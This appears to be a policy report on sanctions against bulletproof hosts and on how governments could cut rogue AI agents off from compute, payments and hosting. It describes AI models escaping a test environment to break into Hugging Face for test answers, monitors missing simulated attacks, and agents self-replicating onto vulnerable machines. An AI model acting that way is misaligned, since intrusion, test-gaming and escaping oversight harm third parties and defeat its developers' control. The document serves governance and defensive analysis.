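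Russia had already acted against Aeza. In April 2025 a Moscow court ordered the detention of Yurii Bozoyan, one of Aeza's three main owners, and two employees on charges that included attempted drug trafficking, The Insider reported. The Treasury says that Russian police also arrested another owner, Arsenii Penzev, over BlackSprut, and that the third, Igor Knyazev, kept the company running in their absence. So Russia could act against a host that helped to sell drugs to Russians, even if it tolerated attacks on foreigners.

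The American listing did not either. On 10 July a British-registered company called Hypercore received a new network number, and on 20 July the security company Silent Push detected Aeza's address ranges moving to it. Hypercore's network already had more than 2,100 addresses, an unusual number for such a new one.

The United States and the United Kingdom listed Hypercore on 19 November, 141 days after the first listing and 122 days after Silent Push noticed the move. They also listed Aeza's new director, another employee, and front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

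The delay gave Aeza most of the benefit of moving. Suppose a host needs nine days to set up again after each listing, about as long as Hypercore took to get its network number. If governments list each successor after 141 days, the host loses at most 6 per cent of its trading time. If they list each one after 19 days, when Silent Push saw the change, the host could lose nearly half. The real losses would probably be smaller, because the old network can keep running during the move.

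Governments had reasons not to act on 20 July. Silent Push could not tell whether Hypercore was Aeza under a new name or a closely allied group that had taken over its business. A government that lists a company because of an address transfer may punish an innocent buyer and may struggle to defend the listing in court. American law partly solves this problem by automatically applying the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but banks and carriers must first find out who owns the company.

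Allied governments also left a gap by listing Aeza at different times. The British sanctions entry for Aeza Group, which Firmas.lv's *Aeza Group LLC* reproduces, is dated 19 November 2025. By then, the group itself had been on the American list for 141 days. Britain also gave a different reason from the Treasury's, saying that Aeza had helped to destabilise Ukraine by hosting the Social Design Agency.

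### Media Land: listed in Washington, free in Riga

Media Land, another St Petersburg host, was an older and better-known target. The National Crime Agency says Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, had served criminals for almost a decade under the name Yalishanda. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia listed him and the company on 19 November 2025, the same day Hypercore was listed. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025) gives 20 November because of the time difference. In all, the United States listed three of Media Land's leaders and three sister companies, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025).

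The penalties are serious for anyone within these countries' reach. In Australia, someone who provides assets to Media Land can face up to ten years in prison, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The EU did not join in at first, and added Media Land, Volosovik and the sister company ML.Cloud to its own cyber sanctions list only on 13 July 2026. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), ML.Cloud provided Media Land's technical infrastructure and was registered in Riga, Latvia. So a company registered inside the EU stayed off the EU's cyber list for almost eight months after three allies had said that it served ransomware gangs.

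Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026) reports that the EU's July listings were part of its first cyber package adopted simultaneously with the United Kingdom. Acting on the same day closes the kind of gap that Aeza and ML.Cloud had. But it can also make every government wait for the last one to agree, and more officials know the names and might leak them.

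### What seizures added

Listing alone did not interrupt Stark or Aeza for long. A seizure at least takes machines away, whether or not the owner cooperates. Stark's business continued under other names in the year after it was listed. Its successor lost about a third of its recently active address ranges in the eight days after the raid.

Seizing servers can also work without sanctions. Daily Security Review's *Dutch Police Dismantle Bulletproof Hosting Platform Used by Cybercriminals* reports that police took roughly 250 servers from another bulletproof host, and it mentions no sanctions listing. The host was probably CrazyRDP. In a forum thread, *Operation Endgame 3.0 took down 1025 servers including CrazyRDP*, a user wrote that CrazyRDP's networks had stopped announcing any addresses and that its website and message channels were gone. The post is weak evidence, written only two days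 after the shutdown, but it describes a much more complete stop than anyone reported after Stark or Aeza was listed.

Police can seize servers only in countries whose governments are willing to act. Zservers and WorkTitans had servers in the Netherlands. If a host keeps all its servers in Russia, other governments must again either press Russia to act or cut the host off from outside.

The EU's listing of Stark contributed to the raid on its successor, because it created the offence that the Dutch investigators are pursuing. Renting rack space to a disreputable host is not usually a crime, and it is hard to prove that a carrier knowingly helped with a particular cyberattack. After the listing, investigators could instead look into whether anyone in the Netherlands was still supplying Stark, directly or indirectly. This took them a year, but an EU listing lets prosecutors in every member state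 pursue the same offence.

In 2026 the United States also tried the reverse order, imposing sanctions after a police takedown. In May, police in Europe and North America dismantled First VPN Service, which hid customers' locations by passing their traffic through its own servers. In July, the US Treasury listed the service and its Ukrainian administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, according to The Hacker News (2026). The listing came too late to interrupt the service, but it may make it harder for him to start another. Waiting also removed the risk that news of the sanctions would leak early and let him move his servers before the police arrived.

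### Carriers and the address registry

A hosting company that changes its name still needs another company to carry its traffic. In May 2024 KrebsOnSecurity named MIRhosting as one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. A year later the EU sanctioned the owners of the other connection, PQ Hosting, but did not sanction MIRhosting. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by September 2025 WorkTitans was reaching the internet through MIRhosting.

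Aeza also kept a large European carrier. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes the German company aurologic as an upstream provider for many high-risk hosts, including Aeza after its listing. On 6 November 2025 Lawrence S. (2025), a Recorded Future researcher, posted that Aeza was announcing about half its address space through aurologic. If aurologic had refused the traffic, Aeza would have had to find another route for all those addresses at once. But an American listing does not directly bind a German company, and a carrier that sells connections to hundreds of networks may not want to judge its customers' customers.

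Carriers have a reasonable argument for not policing their customers. MIRhosting says that its customers manage their own hardware and data, and that their activity should not be attributed to the company. In 2024 Nesterenko said that Stark was one client among many and that he had received no actionable complaints about it. A carrier that cut off every network with some criminal traffic would also disconnect lawful websites, much as banks dropped Somali remitters. The argument is weaker once a government has put the customer on a public sanctions list, and it then depends on whether the carrier recognised the customer's successor.

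After the raid, MIRhosting paused its services to WorkTitans. This was the only refusal by a carrier in the four cases, and its effect is unclear. ELLIO found 484 of WorkTitans' address blocks still reachable on 26 May, so either the pause was incomplete or other networks were carrying them. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if all the large carriers refused a listed host together.

Recorded Future puts more of the responsibility on the registry, RIPE NCC. It argues that sanctions on a host like Stark are ineffective without "meaningful intervention" from the registry, because a host that controls its own address blocks can transfer them to a new company and keep operating. A registry that refused to record such transfers would slow each change of name.

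It would not cut the host off, though, because carriers decide whose traffic to accept and could keep accepting traffic from addresses with an outdated or missing registration. Recorded Future also used the public register to trace Stark's address blocks from one company to the next. If hosts had reason to stay out of the register, investigators might lose that way of tracing them.

### Higher costs or only new names

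Repeated listing should make a host's business more expensive, because the host needs new companies, directors and carriers each time. Each round also names more people, who may lose foreign bank accounts and have to be careful where they travel. Customers may leave too. In a comment on KrebsOnSecurity's September 2025 article, a reader who runs servers said that malicious traffic from Stark's network had fallen sharply, and that most of it had moved to unrelated hosts rather than to Stark's new companies. This is one person's impression, and ELLIO's decoys later recorded heavy scanning from WorkTitans. If the reader is right, the listing hurt Stark, but its customers stayed in business by switching hosts.

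There is better data on repeated action against websites that sell flooding attacks. Police seized many of these sites in two waves, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) measured the effect on their traffic. Before the first wave, the sites had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Many reopened at new addresses, where visits settled at about 5,000 a day after two weeks. The second wave did much less damage. It cut traffic to the reopened sites by 70 per cent, but traffic recovered within two weeks. This result gives little support to the idea that each round of action must hurt more than the last, although seizing a web address is not the same as listing a company.

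Recorded Future judged in August 2025 that the EU's listing of Stark had been "largely ineffective". Its review of the whole year (Recorded Future, 2026) found that high-risk hosts had kept going despite sanctions and police pressure by rebranding quickly. The evidence favours this view for listing alone. Stark's successor was public nine days after Stark was listed, and Aeza's successor had a network within nine days of Aeza's listing, while governments took months to respond. Listing may have raised the hosts' costs, but not enough to make either one stop.

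The Dutch prosecution could change that. Nesterenko says WorkTitans already had Stark's hardware and customers before the sanctions. In the address records, transfers to WorkTitans begin only on 29 May 2025, nine days after the listing, but the machines and contracts could have changed hands earlier. If the prosecutors win, other European carriers will have a strong reason to ask who is behind a new customer that arrives with a listed host's old addresses. If they lose because the business changed hands before the sanctions, a host with twelve days' warning may be able to keep its suppliers.

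## 2023–2026: Who could supply rogue AI agents with compute, payments and hosting

The hosting companies on the sanctions lists had a fair idea of what their customers were doing. A company that rented a server to a rogue AI agent might have no idea, and the right response depends on what it knew. A willing supplier knows or strongly suspects what it is serving and continues anyway. A careless supplier never tried to find out. A deceived supplier checked, but the customer gave it false answers. A hijacked supplier never agreed to serve the agent, which uses its machines or a customer's account without permission.

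A deceived supplier can become a willing one within a day, for example if the police show a hosting company that a rogue agent is running on its servers and the company does nothing.

Besides listing a supplier, governments could impose know-your-customer rules, which require a business to identify its customers before and while it serves them. They could also order a company to shut down a machine, an account or a model.

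### From METR's forecast to agents that pay their own way

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed how future AI agents might copy themselves to new machines and operate outside human control, which it called rogue replication. It concluded that authorities would struggle to shut such agents down. Later researchers have built on this analysis. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that stopping a replicating system capable of catastrophic harm could be "extraordinarily difficult", and mentions a study of measures as drastic as shutting down the global internet. Barnett adds that some replicating agents might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

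In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the best models well short of replication. GPT-5 succeeded on half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while replication was thought to require tasks lasting weeks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, reports that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. At that rate, GPT-5's figure would grow to about 11 hours by December 2026 and to two 40-hour weeks about 20 months later, or sooner if progress speeds up. These figures cover only software tasks, though, and an agent that supports itself must also deal with customers and suppliers.

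*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper, examines whether an agent could pay for itself and describes four levels of independence. At level 1, a person provides the agent's accounts, compute and money, and can stop it by withdrawing them. At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host. A level 3 agent can start copies of itself with other hosts, and a level 4 agent can also change its methods when suppliers or markets change.

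The costs at level 2 include transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper mentions an agent that earned about $200 in roughly a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. It also cites a model, MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with those earnings and running costs would have about $32 left to pay for everything else. On a test of freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent. Models have improved since that test, but in April 2026 the paper still found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

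Level 3 depends on whether the agent starts new copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose 100 copies together produce five more each day. If providers close four a day, the number of copies grows, and if they close six, it eventually falls to zero. Providers can therefore stop the agent even if they miss many copies, but they have to act quickly. Governments took 141 days to list the successor of the Russian host Aeza, which would be far too slow here. A listing could still help by leaving the agent with fewer and more expensive suppliers, until its costs exceed its income.

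*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer but not prevent them altogether. That is a good reason not to promise to eliminate them, but making them rarer would still be worthwhile. Sanctions on al-Qaeda's financiers had a similarly limited aim.

### Willing, careless and deceived suppliers

Bulletproof hosts are the obvious candidates to supply rogue AI agents willingly, because they already take customers that other companies refuse. Putting them on a sanctions list is a fairly good way to deal with them, because the government can describe what the company did wrong, and its banks and network carriers do not want to be listed themselves. A know-your-customer rule would change little, since a host that ignores complaints from the police would presumably ignore the rule too. A shutdown order works if the machines are in a country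 that will enforce it.

Other willing suppliers might not be criminals. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, some developers may release independent agents as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin's inventors released Bitcoin. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes networks that host agents on decentralised infrastructure, so users don't have to trust a single operator. Some of the people who run the machines may believe that nobody should decide which programs can run. The companies that kept processing Tornado Cash payments may have had similar beliefs, and several stopped once a court ruling made the legal risk clearer.

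A know-your-customer rule would probably do the most to change how careless suppliers behave. Without one, a company that rents out small servers has little reason to ask for more than a working means of payment, because extra questions lose customers to competitors that don't ask them. A rule that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage. Listing one careless company might also frighten the others into checking, but they could instead drop a whole group of customers, as banks did with Somali money-transfer firms. That group might be everyone who runs AI agents on rented machines, nearly all of whom do so lawfully. A shutdown order should work well once somebody has found the agent, because a careless company has no particular reason to keep it running.

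Listing a deceived supplier would be unfair and usually pointless, since the company would close the account if told the truth. Better identity checks would help more. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which models completed many of the separate steps of replication but had particular trouble with identity verification. It is unclear how long this difficulty will last as models improve, and identity checks are much less useful against an agent with a human helper.

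Governments often won't know which class a supplier belongs to. A private warning is an easy way to find out, because careless and deceived companies have good reason to act on it. But a willing supplier can use the warning to move its business, as Stark Industries did with twelve days' notice. A short deadline, perhaps a day, would limit that risk.

### July 2026: suppliers that had agreed to nothing

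The best-documented case of hijacked suppliers was an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) later found that they had also used four accounts on four outside services.

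None of these services supplied the agent willingly. The cloud company Modal Labs, whose machines the agent also used, said a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

These models were not rogue in the full sense, because OpenAI was responsible for them and could turn them off. But nobody had authorised the intrusion. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or one that anyone can download. OpenAI confirmed its responsibility on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity independently,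 so the company may have known before then.

During those five days, a sanctions authority could not have named a culprit. It could have identified some of the services the agent had passed through, but sanctioning them would have punished the victims. A know-your-customer rule would not have helped Modal either, because its customer was genuine and the agent was an intruder. If nobody is responsible for an agent, a company might never come forward to confirm whose it was.

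Of the three responses, only shutting the agent down could have worked, and that did not require government action. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Suppliers whose systems are hijacked mostly need better security and a prompt warning from whoever detects the intruder.

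### Know-your-customer rules for rented compute

Banks have long had to identify their customers, and since 2023 several researchers have proposed the same for companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that providers identify the customer and its beneficial owners, the people who really control it or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. It would then watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose, and share information with other providers so that a customer turned away by one could not go to the next. This kind of displacement did much to weaken the sanctions on states that harbored terrorists.

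The United States began to put part of this into practice in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommended extending the checks to American customers with very large computing needs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposed that governments require the largest providers to refuse compute above a set threshold to anyone they had not verified, and that regulators inspect the providers' records.

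All these schemes focus on customers who buy a lot of compute, because they are mainly meant to find out who is training powerful models. A rogue agent needs far less. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four "sparks", apparently small desktop machines, could run GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the attack. A customer renting so little hardware would be far below any threshold designed to catch training. A rule meant to catch rogue agents would also have to cover small customers, which would mean many more checks, higher costs for small providers and less privacy for ordinary users.

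Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, and that most AI chips are in the United States. A handful of companies could therefore close most of the market to a rogue agent. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and an agent doesn't need most of the market, so the number of chips still available to it matters more than the percentage closed off. In a hypothetical market with a million AI chips for rent, providers that check every customer might own 95 per cent of them. If one copy of the agent needed eight chips, the remaining 50,000 could run 6,250 copies.

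RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Rules on cloud access make a dangerous capability more expensive to acquire, but the cost keeps falling, so more people find it worth paying. The rules therefore delay the capability's spread only for a limited time. Governments can lengthen the delay by investing in enforcement, but the rules will work less well once an agent needs only a desktop computer instead of a rented data centre.

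### Payments and identity checks for agents

An agent that pays in cryptocurrency still has to deal with companies at some points. Marino and Juels name exchanges, stablecoin issuers and custodial wallets, in which a company holds the customer's keys. These companies can demand identification or refuse a payment, but Marino and Juels warn that some do this poorly and others operate where no one requires it.

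New payment systems designed for agents could weaken the checks that sellers make. x402, a protocol started by the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay for each request it sends to a website without opening an account. The seller may have no customer file to check. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that x402 had early users in early 2026, while several rival protocols were still drafts. The most mature was the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, which was already in operation. If agents come to pay mainly through a few large companies, those companies will be better placed than thousands of small sellers to turn away a rogue agent.

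Suppliers would need a way to tell a rogue agent from a lawful one. Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) includes "Know Your Agent" among the safeguards for letting software make payments. The person or institution the agent acts for remains legally responsible, and each payment should leave a record of who authorised it and within what limits. A rogue agent would fail an honest check of this kind because it has no responsible person or institution to name.

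The standards for such checks largely exist, but no trusted body yet issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the early web, where many sites lacked certificates to prove their identity until Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for those that people run on their own machines. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 each.

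Until most lawful agents carry credentials, a provider that refuses every agent without them will turn away mostly lawful customers. Credentials are also hard to withdraw. An agent whose owner has abandoned it might still hold one, and without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that the credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem, but Reid and colleagues note that they work badly for long-running agents. For now, identity checks can help a careful provider recognise agents it has good reason to trust, but failing a check doesn't show that an agent is rogue.

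### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a bill that would let the government order some AI companies to turn off a model. Its sponsors are Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, according to Lieu's office. The text is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

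The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system or build it into their own, offer it to others as a service, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off a particular user or shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

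The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after finding that an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system's pursuit of goals that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. A petition to the UN Ombudsperson takes much longer, about a year.

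Such an order would work well against a rogue agent that paid one of these companies for access to its model. The company could close the account, which would leave the agent unable to plan. It would also have to preserve the model and its activity records, which could later help a government defend a sanctions listing in court. The order would be little use against an agent running a downloaded model on somebody else's machines, because the developer could not turn that model off. The bill generally does not cover small hosts or companies that only rent out machines or process payments. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps extend them, but the bill as written targets the businesses that run the largest models.

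It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the July incident. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they broke out. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied.

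An order also comes too late if nobody notices the agent. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its monitoring for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the monitors missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

### Can a sanctions list name an AI agent?

A government that finds a rogue agent may want to put the agent itself on a sanctions list. The UN's lists cover individuals and entities, and software is not obviously either. The 1267 regime would also apply only if the agent had links to ISIL or al-Qaeda, so without such links the Security Council would need to create a new regime.

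American law raises a different problem because the 1977 act behind most US sanctions covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, tokens in an agent's wallet are property because somebody can own them. But if the agent has no owner, it is hard to say which foreign national has an interest in its tokens. The person who released the agent may still legally own the tokens. If that person is American, their ownership may not bring the tokens under the act, and if nobody can identify them, the government may struggle to prove any foreign interest. No court seems to have decided such a case.

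*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that legal systems do not treat AI software as a legal actor and generally hold its developers or operators responsible. It discusses giving agents a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's, so that a court could fine an agent, freeze its funds or require it to carry insurance. Governments could then put the agent itself on a sanctions list. Legal personality could also let developers blame the agent for harm they had caused, so the paper recommends keeping liability for anyone who materially helps to deploy an agent or benefits from doing so.

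Even with a legal basis, a sanctions-list entry for a rogue AI agent would be hard to use. Banks and hosts screen customers by name, date of birth, company number or wallet address. An agent has no date of birth, and its copies can use different accounts and wallet addresses. An entry that gave only a description would produce either no matches or many false ones.

Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by acting against the people and property around the agent. A token issuer can freeze an address without knowing who controls it. The United States could make supplying a rogue AI agent a ground for listing, much as its 2015 order covers anyone who "materially assisted" hackers. It would have to define a rogue agent and show that the supplier had served one, but it would not have to list the agent itself. A foreign company that rents out servers has a registered name, owners and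 usually a bank account, so it is much easier to reach under existing law than its customer is.

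## Listing providers compared with pressing a haven government

Governments have a short and mixed record of pressing other states to give up wanted people. In April 1999, after seven years of UN sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing for trial in the Netherlands. In 1996 Sudan, under UN sanctions over an attempt to kill Egypt's president, made bin Laden leave, and he moved to Afghanistan. The Taliban kept him there through two years of sanctions, until a war drove them from power.

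No government has yet had to choose between pressing a state that shelters a rogue AI agent and listing the agent's suppliers. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote that AI systems had broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Any comparison therefore has to rely on what happened to governments that sheltered terrorists and to companies that were listed, and on calculations with assumed numbers.

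### Decision-makers and evidence

Many governments have to work together to press a single haven government. The UN route can't work against a permanent member of the Security Council, or a country that one protects, because that member can veto the measure. Outside the UN, a coalition has to hold together for as long as the haven resists. One government can start listing providers on its own, but then every company that could serve the agent has to refuse it. Reid and colleagues warn that once agents are copying themselves in an open environment, nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

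A government pressing a haven has to convince other governments, but usually not a court. It needs to know which country the machines are in and that the authorities there won't act. The haven may deny that the agent exists, or declare that it has authorised the agent. In that case the agent would no longer be rogue, because somebody would be responsible for it, and other states could treat its actions as the haven's own.

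Listing requires evidence about each company. Kadi's case established that if a company sues in the EU, the authorities must prove at least one sufficient reason for the listing. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) explain that this could be hard because thousands of agents may act for one person without any outward sign that they are not human users, and machines can generate false clues about who is behind an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak see computing, payment and hosting services as practical choke points, but think governments still need to settle what legal authority they would use to cut off hostile actors.

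### Speed and displacement

Getting a haven government to comply can take years, as it did with Libya. Once it agrees, its police can switch off the machines they know about within hours. A provider can close an account in minutes, but governments took 141 days to list the successor to the Russian host Aeza.

Pressure on a haven also tends to come with a public deadline, which gives the agent time to leave. The Council gave the Taliban a month in 1999, and al-Qaeda used it to move money. An AI agent could leave by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, elsewhere. Barnett puts the weights of the largest downloadable models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

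Pressing a haven government, like listing providers, can drive the target elsewhere, as bin Laden's move from Sudan to Afghanistan shows. An AI agent can move more easily because it doesn't have to travel physically and can already have copies in the next country.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer whom one provider refuses can split its computing between several providers or jurisdictions. An AI agent could do the same. The paper describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. But each provider sees only the chip-hours it supplies. If the threshold were 10,000 chip-hours a month, an agent could rent 8,000 from each of three providers without reaching the threshold at any of them. The providers would have to combine their counts, and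 they could do so only if they knew they were serving the same customer.

### Harm to others and checking the result

Broad sanctions on a haven hurt people who have no say in what their government shelters, which was Malaysia's concern about Afghanistan in 1999. Listing a provider can hurt its lawful customers, as well as people whom nervous companies turn away because they resemble the agent. Even an order to a single, cooperative company can affect people it wasn't aimed at. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which effectively disabled the models for all customers.

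Larger responses do more harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three levels of severity. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the middle includes denying compute and shutting down parts of networks, and the highest includes cutting off power. Closing one account harms few people, but closing a whole cloud region to catch an agent hidden in it could stop hospitals and shops from working.

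It would be hard to check whether either approach had worked. When Libya complied, its two suspects appeared in court, but a haven that claims to have deleted an agent can offer no similar proof. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had been shut down, but not that nobody had kept a copy of the weights on a disk.

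When governments list providers, they can count closed accounts, but that count has the same weakness as the count of frozen money after 2001. After an account closes, the copy of the agent that used it may have stopped or moved elsewhere. A better measure would be an independent estimate of how many copies were still active, perhaps based on their network traffic and payments. Even that could mislead, because a copy that shows no activity may only be dormant.

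### A model of the two approaches

A calculation shows how much the comparison depends on displacement. Let *h* be the share of rogue agents running in the haven, and *q* the probability that its government complies and shuts them all down. The expected cut from pressure, averaged over success and failure, is then a share *qh* of the agents.

Let *r* be the share of agents whose providers refuse them under listing. A share *m* of these agents find a new supplier, so listing removes a share *r*(1 − *m*) of all agents.

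Suppose *h* is 0.6, *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.7. These values are assumed, though *q* lies between the UN's 10 per cent success rate at coercion and the rate of about a third for sanctions in general. Pressure on the haven then removes 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, of the agents. Listing removes 0.7 × (1 − *m*), so it does better unless *m*, the share of displaced agents that find new suppliers, is above about 0.83.

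| Assumed situation | *h* | *q* | *r* | Equal when *m* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| More stubborn haven | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| More compliant haven | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Fewer agents in the haven | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| Fewer refusals by providers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Hardly any refusals | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Never: pressing the haven always does better |

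A value of *m* above 0.83 is plausible for a small population of agents. The hosting providers that governments listed in 2025 were soon operating under other names, and an agent needs only one willing supplier at a time.

A high *m* is much less plausible for a large population, because the remaining suppliers would run out of room. Suppose they have space for 6,000 more copies. If 700 of 1,000 copies lose their providers, all 700 could find a place, and *m* could be 1. If 70,000 of 100,000 copies lose their providers, at most 6,000 could find a place, so *m* could not exceed 0.09. Listing would then remove more than 60 per cent of all copies. It could therefore do a lot to keep rogue agents from becoming numerous but little against the last few hundred.

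### How quickly the agents could grow back

The surviving agents can copy themselves again. If their number doubles every *T* days and governments remove a fraction *f* of them, the number returns to its original level after *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) days. Recovery takes one doubling time if half the agents are removed, about 3.3 if 90 per cent are removed, and about 6.6 if 99 per cent are removed. With a doubling time of two weeks, a 90 per cent cut would be undone in less than seven weeks.

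Pressing the haven looks somewhat better when measured by delay instead of the number of agents removed. If the haven complies, 60 per cent of the agents disappear, which causes a delay of 1.3 doublings. It complies only one time in five, so the average delay is 0.26 doublings. A certain cut of 12 per cent removes the same number of agents on average but causes a delay of only 0.18 doublings. To match 0.26, listing would have to remove about 17 per cent, which means that *m* could be no higher than 0.76.

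These delays are short compared with the time governments take. If the agents double every two weeks, their number grows about a thousandfold in 141 days, so a government that acted once every 141 days would have to remove 99.9 per cent of them each time to keep the number steady. The agents would double about twice during a 30-day ultimatum to a haven.

Listing may therefore do more good by slowing the growth in the number of agents than by removing them. Cutting a population's growth from 5 per cent a day to 1 per cent extends its doubling time from about two weeks to ten. Higher prices could slow growth because each new copy has to cover its own costs. The blog-writing agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* earned about $200 in a week, and the paper's example of low running costs comes to $168 over the same period. If the only willing supplier charged 20 per cent more, such an agent's running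 costs alone would exceed its earnings. It could then survive only by earning more or by stealing what it needs.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is hijacked compute, which an agent can use even if suppliers refuse to serve it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports tests in which a downloadable model copied itself from one vulnerable machine to the next. Sometimes an agent barely has to break in. Moyo (2026), in *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*, reports that the application the OpenAI agent used on Modal's cloud was designed to run code from anyone on the internet.

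If 30 per cent of the agents ran on hijacked machines, and providers refused 70 per cent of the rest, *r* would fall from 0.7 to 0.49. The two approaches would then be equal when *m* is about 0.76. Listing could do worse than this, because agents that lose a paid account might turn to hijacking, which would also raise *m*. A haven's police could at least disconnect hijacked machines in their own territory, if they could find them.

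State-owned providers are a problem for listing too. A data centre owned by the haven's government is unlikely to refuse an agent that the government protects, and private companies there may not dare to. The model's starting values don't account for this. They put 60 per cent of the agents in the haven and have providers refuse 70 per cent of all agents, which is possible only if at least half of the agents in the haven have suppliers who obey a foreign list. If none do, *r* can't exceed 0.4. And if more than five sixths of the agents are in a haven where no supplier obeys the list, pressing its government works better than listing even if no displaced agent finds a new supplier.

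The model also overstates the effect of pressing the haven, because it assumes that no agent there escapes. If half of them leave before the police arrive, the expected cut falls from 12 to 6 per cent, and listing does better unless *m* is above 0.91. If agents from the haven found new homes just as often as those that providers refuse, *m* would affect both options equally and drop out of the comparison. Listing would then do better whenever *r* was greater than *qh*, and here *r* is almost six times *qh*. So the figure of 0.83 depends on the haven acting suddenly and everywhere at once while providers act one by one.

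The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of each approach and treats every agent as equally dangerous. An agent that sends spam counts as much as one that breaks into power stations, though governments would accept far more disruption to stop the second.

### Is paid access to compute easy to close?

AI safety researchers have disagreed about how easily governments could stop rogue agents from buying compute. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that researchers were paying too little attention to AI systems that copy themselves and adapt in the wild. Segerie feared that a point of no return was approaching and wanted a nonproliferation treaty.

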